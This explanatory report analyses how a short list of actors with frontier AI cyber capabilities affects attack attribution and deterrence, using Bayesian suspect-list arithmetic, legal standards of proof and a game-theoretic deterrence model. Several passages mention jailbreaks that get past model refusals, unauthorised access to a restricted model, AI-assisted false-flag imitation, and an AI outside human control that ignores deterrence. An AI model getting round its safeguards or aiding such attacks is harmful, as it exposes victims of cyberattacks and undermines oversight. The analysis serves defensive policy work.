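# Attribution and deterrence when only a few actors can deploy dangerous AI capabilities

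## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Attribution means identifying who is responsible for an attack. Deterrence means discouraging an attack before it happens, most often by making a would-be attacker expect a punishment that outweighs the gain. Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, because nobody can punish an unidentified attacker. The problem of identifying attackers is much older than artificial intelligence. It comes up when investigators trace smuggled nuclear material to its source or ask whether a germ came from a laboratory. It comes up constantly with computer intrusions, where the attacker may sit in one country, work through a computer in another and strike a target in a third.

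The newest AI models can find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and for a while very few people may have access to the best of them. In April 2026 Anthropic offered one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In September, following the plan in its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI began a wide release of GPT-6 Astra but reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

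If few can use a dangerous tool, its users may find it hard to stay anonymous. As an argument about deterrence, the thought has five steps:

1. Only a few actors can carry out a certain kind of attack.
2. When such an attack happens, the list of suspects is therefore short.
3. Because the list is short, investigators can name the culprit.
4. Capable actors know this, and so they expect punishment.
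5. Expecting punishment, they do not attack.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Investigators work from a suspect list of actors they believe to be capable, but the list may omit a thief with a stolen copy or a government with a secret programme. Even if the list correctly names four actors, investigators still need evidence to work out which of the four was responsible, though a short list improves their starting odds. A government may name the culprit correctly and then do nothing, because the culprit is a nuclear power or because revealing the proof would expose a spy. And an attacker who fully expects punishment may still think the gain is worth it.

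The words "a certain kind of attack" also limit the claim to attacks that need a scarce capability. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a model that is better in every way may give no advantage on a task simple enough for an inferior one. Breaking into a hospital that has not updated its software for a year does not require a frontier model, so the scarcity of frontier models does not help investigators identify the attacker. Capable actors therefore have to be counted separately for each kind of attack.

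### Machine, model, operator, sponsor

"Who did it?" can have several correct answers at once. Lin's 2016 essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine an intrusion came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. AI agents, which are models that carry out long chains of actions on their own, add a fourth level, the model, between the machine and the person. This report calls the four levels machine, model, operator and sponsor.

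Someone attacks a US Department of Defense computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman named Karen. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian organised crime group, has taken it over. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in the FSB, the Russian security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan mentioned to Sergey over dinner that some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble. Neither man talked about hacking. In this version of the story, George gives the job to an AI agent instead of typing the commands himself.

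Attribution to a **machine** starts from the internet address that the attack left on the San Francisco computer. Investigators look up the service provider that owns the address, subpoena the subscriber's name, and search Karen's home with a warrant. On her computer they find malware that periodically contacts an address in Greece, which they can trace next. Tracing can fail if the service provider has deleted its records or shares one address among many customers. Investigators may also be unable to examine a computer in another country without that country's help.

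Attribution to a **model** means identifying which AI system did the work. Investigators would examine the code and commands that the agent left behind, and ask the companies that run such models whether their records show matching activity. If both point to the same company's model, the investigators know what broke in and who built it, but not who gave the order, just as knowing who made a gun does not tell them who fired it. If George ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on his own computer, no company has any records to search.

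Finding the **operator** means identifying George as the person at the keyboard in Greece. Technical traces alone cannot do this, because anyone could have been sitting there. Lin's investigators combine weaker clues. Chinese and Romanian hackers have used this Greek address before, and mostly Chinese hackers have used the malware on Karen's computer. George asked about security at the San Francisco facility eight days before the attack, in a private Chinese forum that US intelligence has infiltrated. The malware clue weakens if an AI agent writes new malware for the job, because that malware has no history of earlier use.

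The **sponsor** is the party to blame for setting the operator to work. It could be Greece, where George sat, China, whose citizen he is, the crime group, or Russia, because of the friendship between Ivan and Sergey. Lin thinks a plausible case exists for each, and that choosing among them is partly a legal and political judgement that computer forensics cannot replace. He contrasts this with a missile fired from a foreign warship, where other states hold the ship's government responsible and a government that blames a rogue captain has to prove it. Lin's explanation is that, historically, only states could build and use weapons that threaten national security. This is an older form of the short-list argument, and with warships it lets the victim go straight from the machine to the sponsor. Lin finds it unclear how such conventions carry over to cyber incidents.

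Investigators need not establish the levels in order. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese hacking group in 2013, it had high confidence that a particular unit of the Chinese army was behind the group but was far less sure of the hackers' real names. A victim needs to identify the machine to block an attack, the operator to prosecute, and the sponsor to retaliate against a state. A short list of AI developers helps most directly with identifying the model, but prosecution or retaliation still requires tracing the attack from the model to a person or a government.

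### Punishment and denial

The five-step argument relies on deterrence by punishment. Its simplest form is a comparison between what the attacker stands to gain and what the attacker expects to pay. Write G for the gain, C for the cost of the punishment, and p for the probability that the punishment comes. The attacker holds back when

G < p × C.

If an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and punishment would mean a loss of 50, deterrence requires p, the probability of punishment, to be above 0.2. That probability is the product of the chances that someone notices the attack, names the right actor, and carries out the punishment. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 (made-up numbers for a government that seldom retaliates), p is about 0.16 and the expected punishment is about 8, so the attack is still worthwhile. Perfect attribution would raise the expected punishment only to 9, which is still too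 low to deter the attack. Doubling the chance that the government follows through, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise it to about 16 without any improvement in attribution. Better attribution can therefore be enough to deter an attack when the other two probabilities are reasonably high, but it makes very little difference when either is low.

All these quantities are the attacker's estimates. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that aggressors have no reason to hold back unless they think someone might catch them. Lin is more hopeful. He argues that intruders can never be fully confident of staying hidden, and that this remaining risk makes deterrence in cyberspace possible. If attackers cannot tell in advance when investigators will succeed, investigators do not need to succeed every time for deterrence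 to work. But an attacker who wrongly believes he is invisible will go ahead, however good the investigators are. Generous and colleagues add that the comparison may not apply at all to a powerful AI system outside human control, which might not respond to threats as people and governments do.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it less likely to succeed, which lowers the attacker's expected gain. In the example above, if better defences cut the chance of success from certainty to one half, the expected gain drops from 10 to 5. That is less than the expected punishment of 8, so the attacker is deterred. Because denial doesn't depend on better attribution or harsher punishment, it also protects against attackers who are beyond the reach of any court or army. Its drawback is that the defence has to work everywhere, every time.

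With AI, denial includes repairing software before attackers find the flaws and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Neither gives complete protection. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying, though further layers of monitoring may catch the attempts.

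Restricting access to a model combines deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. It keeps the tool from people without access, and it supports punishment by producing a list of those who have it. If few serious attacks involved restricted models, the reason would therefore be hard to identify. The people with access might fear exposure, the people who would misuse the models might never have got access, or the companies might have chosen trustworthy partners to begin with. Only the first explanation would support the five-step argument.

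### Three pools that "few actors" can mean

"Only a few actors can do this" sounds like one claim, but it can refer to three different groups of very different sizes.

The smallest group consists of the **developers who hold the model's weights**, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without safeguards. Lohn suggests this group might stay small because training may be too expensive for most, or because the decisive advance may be a secret algorithm or a chip that others cannot copy. He also notes that a government with classified data and its own hacking tools could keep a lead in AI for cyber offence without leading in AI generally. Such a government would be a capable actor but would be missing from any list of leading AI companies.

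Then there are the **customers allowed to use the dangerous capability**. Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners for Mythos Preview, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation can have many users, so the number of people with access is probably far higher than 200. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes David Lindner, a security officer at Contrast Security, who reckoned that thousands of people probably had access even when there were about 40 partners. This is an outsider's rough estimate, but it is not implausible for companies of that size.

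Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports a plan to release the model to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and to software developers within days, with the strongest cyber features held back for trusted testers. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version can review and repair code but refuses requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. Subscribers and testers therefore use the same underlying model, and safeguards keep subscribers from using its strongest cyber features. A subscriber who gets past the safeguards joins the pool of capable actors without appearing on the list of testers. Even when only one developer has built such a model, it may have millions of users, too many possible operators to check by hand. Lohn similarly notes that providers, the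 companies that run models on their own servers for others, can reject customers and keep records, but that this may become impractical with enough users and requests.

The hardest group to count is **outsiders who can steal or copy the capability**. Quiroz-Gutierrez relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. They reportedly kept using it, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating the claim. Lindner concluded that China must have gained access too, but inferred this from how easily amateurs did it, without direct evidence.

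People in the Discord group had borrowed access to a model that still ran on someone else's servers, where their activity could leave records. A thief who took the weights could use the model without leaving such records. Others may not need to steal anything, because they can build an equivalent. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need access to the most advanced cyber tools for defence. If that is right, "few" will be accurate for perhaps a year, and Anthropic itself expects to give access to more users than those on its original short list.

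### When many have the capability

The opposite case is diffusion, the spread of a capability to many actors. Once anyone can download a capable model, anyone might have carried out an attack, so investigators can no longer narrow the suspects to a few capable actors. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think cyberattacks are heading this way. Before AI, they argue, the number of attacks depended on the number of trained people, and an attack was worth launching only if an extra dollar spent on it returned more than a dollar. The threat of criminal prosecution also held attackers back. AI removes the need for training and lowers the cost of each attack. It also removes the human clues analysts have used to recognise attackers, such as reused malware, working hours and file-naming habits. Motive becomes less useful as evidence because small groups can do what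 only states could do before, and identifying which state stood to benefit rules out fewer suspects. Murphy and Stone expect more attackers to be "willing to take their chances", which corresponds to a smaller p in the inequality above.

It is a forecast, and they allow that defenders will eventually find new methods. Lohn, who calls his assessments preliminary, sees the same difficulty with shared tools. If Russian and Chinese hackers have the same AI write their attack scripts, the scripts do little to help investigators tell the two apart. An attacker could also run a false flag operation by directing the AI to imitate another group's habits. But he thinks many clues would survive even a fully automated attack, including the motive, the ownership of the servers the attackers used, and the communications of whoever gave the orders. AI may also help investigators assemble such clues faster,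 while a response is still useful.

Shared traces can make attacks hard to attribute even while a capability remains concentrated. If several customers use one company's model for hacking, their intrusions will tend to look alike, and identifying the model with certainty does not rule out any of those customers. The company's records of who asked for what could tell them apart, but those records cover only the attackers who kept using the company's servers.

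## How much does a shorter list of suspects help an investigator?

Suppose an intruder scrambles stolen files in an unusual way, and one in twenty innocent hacking groups has the same habit. Investigators pick a suspect and find the habit in that group's past work. How sure they should be that they have the right group depends on how many other groups could have carried out the attack, because each of them may share the habit by coincidence.

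If there are five suspects, one is guilty and certainly has the habit. Among the other four, an average of 4/20 = 0.2 will share it by coincidence. The expected number of suspects with the habit is therefore 1.2, and the chance that a suspect with the habit is guilty is 1/1.2, or about 83%. With 50 suspects, the expected number is 3.45 and the chance is 29%. With 5,000 suspects, about 250 innocent groups share the habit and the chance is 0.4%. The one-in-twenty habit and the numbers in the examples that follow are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

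Forensic statisticians call this the island problem. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2012) analyses a version in which an unknown inhabitant of an island has committed a crime, the criminal has a known characteristic, and a randomly chosen islander is found to have it too. The probability that this islander is guilty is one divided by the expected number of islanders with the characteristic, as in the hacking example.

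The more general form uses the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if someone else is. A guilty group is certain to have the habit and an innocent one has it with probability 1/20, so L is 20. Each of the N suspects starts with the same probability, 1/N. The evidence makes the leading suspect L times as likely as each of the others. Give the leading suspect a weight of L and each of the other N − 1 suspects a weight of 1, and the leading suspect's share of the total is

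probability of guilt = L / (L + N − 1).

People easily confuse the probability of a match with the probability of guilt. Slooten and Meester recall *People v. Collins*, in which a couple fitted witnesses' descriptions and the prosecution estimated that only one couple in twelve million would fit them. The jury convicted, and the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict in 1968. If twelve million other couples could have committed the crime, we would expect one of them to fit by coincidence. Based on the match alone, the accused couple's chance of being guilty would then be near 50%.

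To be 95% sure which of N suspects is responsible, investigators need a likelihood ratio, L, of at least 19(N − 1). That is 76 with five suspects, 931 with 50, and about 95,000 with 5,000. It is easy to imagine a habit that one innocent group in 76 shares, but nobody could establish that a habit occurs in only one group in 95,000, because there are not that many hacking groups to compare.

A large pool is less of an obstacle if investigators have several independent clues, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two clues with an L of 20 are together worth 400, three are worth 8,000 and four are worth 160,000. Reaching 95% therefore takes two such clues with five suspects, three with 50 and four with 5,000, so a pool a thousand times larger requires only two more clues. Three habits that come with the same hacking tool are not independent and count as one clue, because anyone using the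 tool would show all three.

Investigators also have to estimate how rare a habit is, and Slooten and Meester show that uncertainty in this estimate weakens the evidence. If the estimated share of innocent groups with the habit is p, with a standard deviation of σ, investigators should use p + σ²/p instead of p. When σ is as large as p, the one-in-twenty habit has to count as one-in-ten, so L falls from 20 to 10 and confidence with five suspects falls from 83% to 71%. AI adds to this uncertainty, because old records are a poor guide to how rare a pattern is once many groups have an AI write their exploits.

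### When the number of suspects makes no difference

Some evidence is equally reliable whether the list of suspects is short or long. Suppose an informant on a criminal forum names the right culprit 60% of the time, regardless of the number of suspects, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to name any of the innocent ones. The suspect she names is then 60% likely to be guilty, whether there are five suspects or 5,000.

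The formula still holds, but L now grows with the number of suspects. With five suspects, she names any given innocent suspect 10% of the time, so L is 0.6/0.1 = 6. With 5,000 suspects, she names any given innocent suspect about 0.008% of the time, so L is about 7,500. In general, L is 1.5(N − 1), and substituting this into the formula cancels N.

A shorter list of suspects helps most when investigators have only resemblances to work with, and least when they have a direct source. An analyst who compares coding styles benefits because each group removed from the list is one fewer whose style might resemble the attacker's. A shorter list adds little when an informant was in the room as the order was given, because she knows who did it without having to rule anyone out.

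The informant's errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose that when another group is guilty, half of her wrong answers name the same notorious group. She then names the notorious group in 60% of its own attacks and 20% of everyone else's, so an accusation against it has an L of only 3. If all suspects are equally likely beforehand, the notorious group is guilty in 43% of the cases in which she names it when there are five suspects, but in only 6% when there are 50. The size of the pool matters again because each additional suspect adds attacks that she may wrongly blame on the notorious group. False flags tend to have the same effect, since an attacker has good reason to imitate a group that investigators already suspect.

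The actors on a short list can also be hard to tell apart. If two of five suspects use the same tool, evidence of that tool might make each of them 20 times as likely as any of the other three. Each would then have a probability of 20/(20 + 20 + 3), or 47%, compared with 83% if the evidence favored only one suspect. Customers of the same AI company could easily be this hard to distinguish.

### The attacker who is not on the list

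The formula assumes that the guilty actor is on the list. Suppose instead that there are five listed suspects and a 20% chance that the attacker is someone else, perhaps a thief with a stolen copy of the model. The five share the remaining 80%, so each starts at 16%. If investigators then find evidence with an L of 20 against one suspect, that suspect's weight rises to 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, while the other four together stay at 0.64 and the unlisted attacker stays at 0.2. That suspect's probability is now 3.2/4.04, or about 79%. This is slightly below the 83% for a complete list, because the evidence counts against the unlisted attacker as well as the other four suspects.

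The leading suspect is no longer the most likely culprit if the unlisted attacker imitates it perfectly. The evidence is then as probable from the imitator as from the suspect, so the imitator's weight rises from 0.2 to 4. The suspect's probability falls to 3.2/7.84, or about 41%, and the unlisted attacker's is 51%. Collecting more evidence of the same kind hardly helps, because the imitator would have left all of it too. Even a likelihood ratio L of a million leaves the suspect at 44%. If the imitation would succeed only half the time, the suspect's probability at the original L is 55%.

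Investigators can check everyone on a short list, which is impractical with a long one. Suppose they examine all five suspects and find the habit in only one. The other four are ruled out, leaving a suspect with a weight of 0.16 and an unlisted attacker with a weight of 0.2 × 1/20 = 0.01. The suspect's probability rises to 94%, and the remaining 6% is the chance that the attacker is not on the list. If an unlisted attacker could imitate the habit perfectly, the same search would leave the suspect's probability at 44%.

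So a short list is reliable only if investigators are right to believe it is complete. A list may be short because few actors have the capability or because investigators know of only a few, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. If investigators wrongly strike three of five equally likely suspects off the list, the same evidence appears to give a probability of 20/21, or 95%, that the leading suspect is responsible. The correct figure is still 83%, and the extra 12 points come from the wrongful exclusions. Investigators have made this kind of mistake in real cases.

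That doesn't mean investigators should add every name they can think of. Slooten and Meester show that doubling the length of the list makes a single match more trustworthy only if it more than doubles the odds that the culprit is on the list. In the example the odds are 4 to 1, so five additional names are worth adding only if they raise the chance that the list includes the culprit from 80% to above 89%. Otherwise they mostly add coincidental matches. A government that may have a secret hacking model probably belongs on the list, while a company that merely owns a large data centre probably does not.

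Investigators have to rely on judgement for the 20%. The developers are often best placed to make that judgement, but they may not know about a theft either.

### Suspects who are not equally likely

Real suspects are rarely equally likely at the outset. Lin lists history and geopolitics among the sources of attribution, along with technical forensics, informants and intercepted communications. A state that has attacked the same ministry twice before, and is now in a dispute with the government concerned, is a more likely culprit than one with no quarrel. If motive and past conduct put one of five suspects at 60% and the others at 10% each, evidence with an L of 20 against the leading suspect raises its probability to 97%, while the same evidence against one of the others raises its probability to only 69%.

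Motive can also shorten a long list. Suppose 5,000 actors were capable of the attack but only five had an obvious reason to attack this target, and investigators divide 80% evenly among those five and spread the remaining 20% over everyone else. Evidence with an L of 20 against one of the five then gives a 79% probability that it was responsible, the same as with five listed suspects and an unlisted attacker. When motive is informative, the number of capable actors may therefore matter much less than the number who are both capable and interested. Motive helps when the target is a particular ministry but does little for ransomware, since almost any criminal would like the money.

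Past conduct is a good guide only if past attributions were correct. The essay *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that false accusations can lead to circular reasoning and worsen hostility between governments. If investigators wrongly blame a state for one attack and raise its starting probability for the next from 20% to 60%, evidence that would have put the probability of its guilt at 83% now puts it at 97%. The essay also notes that people generally, though not universally, assume sophisticated attacks come from states. That assumption relies on few actors being capable of such attacks, so it weakens once AI gives small groups the same skill.

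Equal starting odds are also open to objection. Slooten and Meester doubt that a calculation based on them could serve as legal evidence. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) argues that it seems unreasonable to assign someone a probability of guilt merely for belonging to the population. Its alternative starts with no belief that any particular individual is guilty and full belief that one of them is, and gives a different answer from the formula. The objection is most serious when the list is very short. On a list of two, each suspect starts with a 50% probability of guilt simply for being capable, before anyone has looked at evidence. A government accused on that basis could fairly complain that investigators were holding its technical skill against it.

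### How sure is sure enough?

How sure investigators need to be depends on what they want to do with the attribution. *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* (2020) distinguishes criminal law, international law and policy, each of which has its own logic and rules.

**Intelligence judgements** don't require a fixed level of certainty, but analysts have to state how certain they are. In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "very likely" as a probability of 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. An analyst would therefore describe a suspect with an 83% probability of guilt as "very likely" guilty, and would need at least 95% to say "almost certain".

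Analysts also report their confidence as low, moderate or high, on a separate scale from probability. According to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, they must not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a state is very likely responsible, then say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence because she does not know whether her list of suspects is complete. National Intelligence University traces the duty to explain confidence levels partly to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress called for analysts to express their uncertainty properly.

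Criminal conviction requires the highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, describes this as evidence that leaves no room for rational doubt. The next standard down is "clear and convincing evidence", which makes a claim highly probable. "Preponderance of evidence" is lower still and only has to outweigh the evidence on the other side. The lowest standard, prima facie evidence, is enough to presume a fact until someone rebuts it.

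**Sanctions** have no single standard of evidence in international law. Many are what lawyers call retorsion, unfriendly acts that break no legal duty, such as ending aid that no treaty promised. The European members of Chen's group hold that international law sets no particular level of evidence for a state that takes such acts on its own. If the state has the wrong culprit, its act may be unjust but is still lawful under international law, though its domestic law may require more evidence. Sanctions that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty, are riskier because the state has to justify them as countermeasures against an earlier wrong. According to CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law even if its attribution was reasonable. CCDCOE adds that international courts tend to ask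 for clear and convincing evidence in such disputes, although the exact standard remains unsettled.

**Armed retaliation** is lawful only as self-defence. Chen and colleagues report a prevailing view that more severe responses should require stronger proof, so force would need some of the strongest. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of exceptionally grave charges. But Davis argues in a 2022 paper, summarised by ComplexDiscovery, that current law is wrongly stricter about countermeasures than about force. A state that takes countermeasures has no excuse for error, while a state that uses force in self-defence needs only to have acted reasonably. Davis would require a preponderance of evidence for countermeasures and the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence for self-defence.

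The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the response. Suppose that punishing an innocent actor is k times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Punishment then does more good than harm on average only when the probability of guilt is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 75% if punishing the innocent is three times as bad, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad. With N equally likely suspects, the likelihood ratio needed is k(N − 1). Most legal standards have no official number, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

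| Probability of guilt required | L needed with 5 suspects | L needed with 50 suspects | L needed with 5,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 49 | 4,999 |
| 75% | 12 | 147 | 14,997 |
| 95% | 76 | 931 | 94,981 |

Going from five suspects to 50 multiplies the evidence needed by about 12, while raising the required confidence from 50% to 95% multiplies it by 19. A government may therefore need stronger evidence to bomb one of five suspects than to expel a few diplomats when there are 50 suspects.

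Governments have said little about where they would draw these lines. Chen and colleagues quote Germany as asking for "a sufficient level of confidence", which is vague. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and Brazil says the difficulty of attribution must not become a reason to lower the standard. No state whose position Chen and colleagues reviewed accepts a legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. States have attached a likelihood or confidence level to only a few of their public accusations, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*.

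Allies often have to judge an accusation on less evidence than the victim has, and they may disagree even when the evidence is the same. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, argue that victims are more likely to be angry, and that anger makes people more certain and more eager to blame someone. They found some support for this in an experiment where about 400 people read about a fictional terrorist attack. The participants were survey respondents, not officials with access to intelligence, so the result is only suggestive. If governments behave similarly, a victim with a list of two suspects may feel sure which one is responsible, while the allies it wants to join its sanctions still think the odds are close to even.

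## Does easier attribution make attackers hold back?

Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects before an attack, whereas counting suspects begins after one. Those expectations depend partly on what the other suspects are doing. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) present a mathematical model of several potential attackers and one defender. They had cyberattacks between states in mind, but the model fits any attack that is hard to trace.

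### Many attackers, one defender

One of n potential attackers may randomly get an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence about what happened, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. A **false alarm** occurred in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database that was actually a test by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. Iran suffered a **detection failure** when it blamed the damage from the Stuxnet worm on faulty parts and poor engineering. **Misidentification** means blaming the wrong attacker, as US investigators did in 1998 when they initially attributed intrusions by three teenagers to Iraq.

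An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so x measures the gain relative to the loss from retaliation. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent suspect. It therefore retaliates only when its probability that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.05, it has to be more than 95% sure. The attackers don't know y exactly, and the defender doesn't know each attacker's x exactly.

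After a signal s, the defender's probability that attacker i is guilty is

γ a_i π_i(s) / ( n π_0(s) + γ Σ_j a_j [π_j(s) − π_0(s)] )

where

- γ is the probability that somebody gets an opportunity to attack, with each of the n attackers equally likely to be the one;
- a_i is the probability that attacker i takes its opportunity;
- π_i(s) is the probability of the signal s if i attacked;
- π_0(s) is the probability of the same signal if nobody attacked;
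- Σ_j means adding up over all the attackers.

The numerator reflects how often an attack by i produces the signal, and the denominator reflects how often the signal arises from any cause, including false alarms. If everyone attacks equally often and there are no false alarms, the fraction reduces to L / (L + N − 1), as in the previous section. Because the fraction now includes a_i, an actor that the defender expects to attack often is more suspect on the same evidence.

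Attacker i strikes when its gain is above a cutoff:

cutoff for i = Σ_s [π_i(s) − π_0(s)] r_i(s)

Here r_i(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after signal s, and the sum runs over all the signals. The bracket measures how much more likely a signal becomes because i attacked, so the sum is the increase in i's risk of retaliation from attacking. Suppose a government faces a 30% risk of retaliation even when it does nothing, because it may be blamed for others' attacks or false alarms, and a 40% risk if it attacks. Only the extra 10 percentage points deter it. If the risk were 40% either way, the threat of retaliation would not deter it. The p in the inequality G < p × C should therefore be the increase in the probability of punishment.

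### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Suppose the evidence about an attack is 16 times as probable if attacker B did it as if attacker A did. If A and B attack equally often, the defender is 16/17, or 94%, sure that B is guilty. If A attacks four times as often as B, the same evidence makes the defender only 16/20, or 80%, sure. A defender that requires 90% certainty would retaliate in the first case but not the second. A's more frequent attacks therefore make it safer for B to attack, even though B's behaviour and methods are the same in both cases.

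The central result of Baliga and colleagues is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too. The defender suspects the aggressive attacker more after every signal and the others less, so the others face less retaliation for a given attack. Wolitzky explains in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that a country that always blames Russia and China first lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

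The increases don't reinforce each other without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has a single equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that nobody has reason to change. In many economic models of crime waves, by contrast, the same conditions can produce either a lot of crime or very little.

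### Two capable attackers against ten

Baliga and colleagues don't discuss an actor that loses the ability to attack, but their result can be applied to that case. An actor without the capability is equivalent to one that never gains from attacking. Its a_i falls to zero, the denominator shrinks, and every remaining attacker becomes more suspect after the same evidence. The remaining actors should therefore attack less often, or at least no more often. Diffusion would have the opposite effect, since each newly capable actor that is willing to attack provides cover for the existing attackers.

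To see how large the effect could be, suppose that ten actors can carry out an attack. All the numbers in this example are invented. The defender detects every attack and has no false alarms. Its evidence points to the right actor 64% of the time and to each of the other nine 4% of the time. The confidence the defender requires before retaliating is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, and each attacker's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full harm it would suffer from retaliation. Then eight of the ten actors lose the capability, and everyone knows they have lost it.

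| | Ten capable actors | Two capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's confidence when the evidence points to a capable actor | 64% | 94% |
| Chance that it then retaliates | 28% | 88% |
| An attacker's risk of retaliation if it attacks | 18% | 56% |
| Share of opportunities that a capable actor uses | 82% | 44% |

The risk of retaliation is 64% multiplied by the chance that the defender acts. With two capable actors, the risk does not rise above 56% because the evidence points to one of the eight incapable actors about a third of the time. The defender can rule out that actor, but the two capable actors are then equally likely to be responsible, so it is never confident enough to retaliate. If investigators looked again in these cases and found evidence that distinguished the two capable actors as well as the original evidence would, the risk would rise to 83% and each would take only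 17% of its opportunities to attack.

Most of the fall in attacks comes from limiting how many actors have the capability, rather than from deterrence. If 100 opportunities are spread evenly over the ten actors, there are 82 attacks when all ten are capable. If only two are capable and they behave as before, there are 16, because the other eight can no longer attack. Deterrence then reduces the 16 to about 9, which is a large proportional drop but a much smaller absolute one.

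The result also depends on several conditions that may not hold.

**The defender has to know who lost the capability.** If it still suspects all ten actors, its confidence stays at 64% and the two that remain capable behave as before. The opposite error is worse, because an actor the defender wrongly believes incapable never faces retaliation and can attack whenever it likes. In the model, the defender knows every potential attacker and correctly estimates how often each attacks. Baliga and colleagues leave uncertainty about capabilities to later work.

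Having fewer capable actors deters attacks only if the defender can tell them apart. If two remain and leave identical traces, as customers of one AI company might, the defender is never confident enough to retaliate, and both attack at every opportunity. They would attack more often than they did when there were ten capable actors with distinct habits.

**The model assumes that scarcity doesn't make attacks more valuable.** One attacker's gain, x, doesn't depend on what the others do. But a hacking tool that only two governments have may be worth more to them than one that everybody has, because its targets have had less reason to prepare. If scarcity raises x enough, the extra gain could outweigh the extra risk.

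Finally, the defender must wait until after the attack to decide how to respond. Baliga and colleagues show that if it can instead commit to a policy in advance, an increase in one attacker's aggression no longer always makes the others more aggressive, so a decrease isn't guaranteed to make them less aggressive either.

### When better evidence backfires

Having fewer suspects makes attribution easier, and so does buying better sensors or hiring better analysts. Baliga and colleagues find that these investments don't always reduce attacks. They assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. This matters because an improvement kept secret could only help the defender.

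Four kinds of improvement always help, or at least do no harm:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender can also identify the attackers correctly;
- detecting more attacks while identifying attackers as well as before;
- reducing false alarms, because each alert then justifies more suspicion;
- ceasing to notice attacks that the defender detects but cannot pin on anyone with enough confidence to respond.

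Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence when the defender can't tell who launched them. If the United States can't tell independent hackers from hackers working for Iraq, it may hesitate to respond when Iraq does attack. The United States would deter Iraq better if it never noticed the independent hackers, whom it wasn't going to punish anyway. AI tools that let amateurs produce intrusions resembling a government's would make this problem more common.

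Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the new detections are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israel's attacks, but it is 76% sure of the attacker when an alert points to Israel and certain when one points to Saudi Arabia. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. It is no longer sure enough to retaliate when an alert points to Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of these Saudi attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in alerts that point to Israel to two thirds. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

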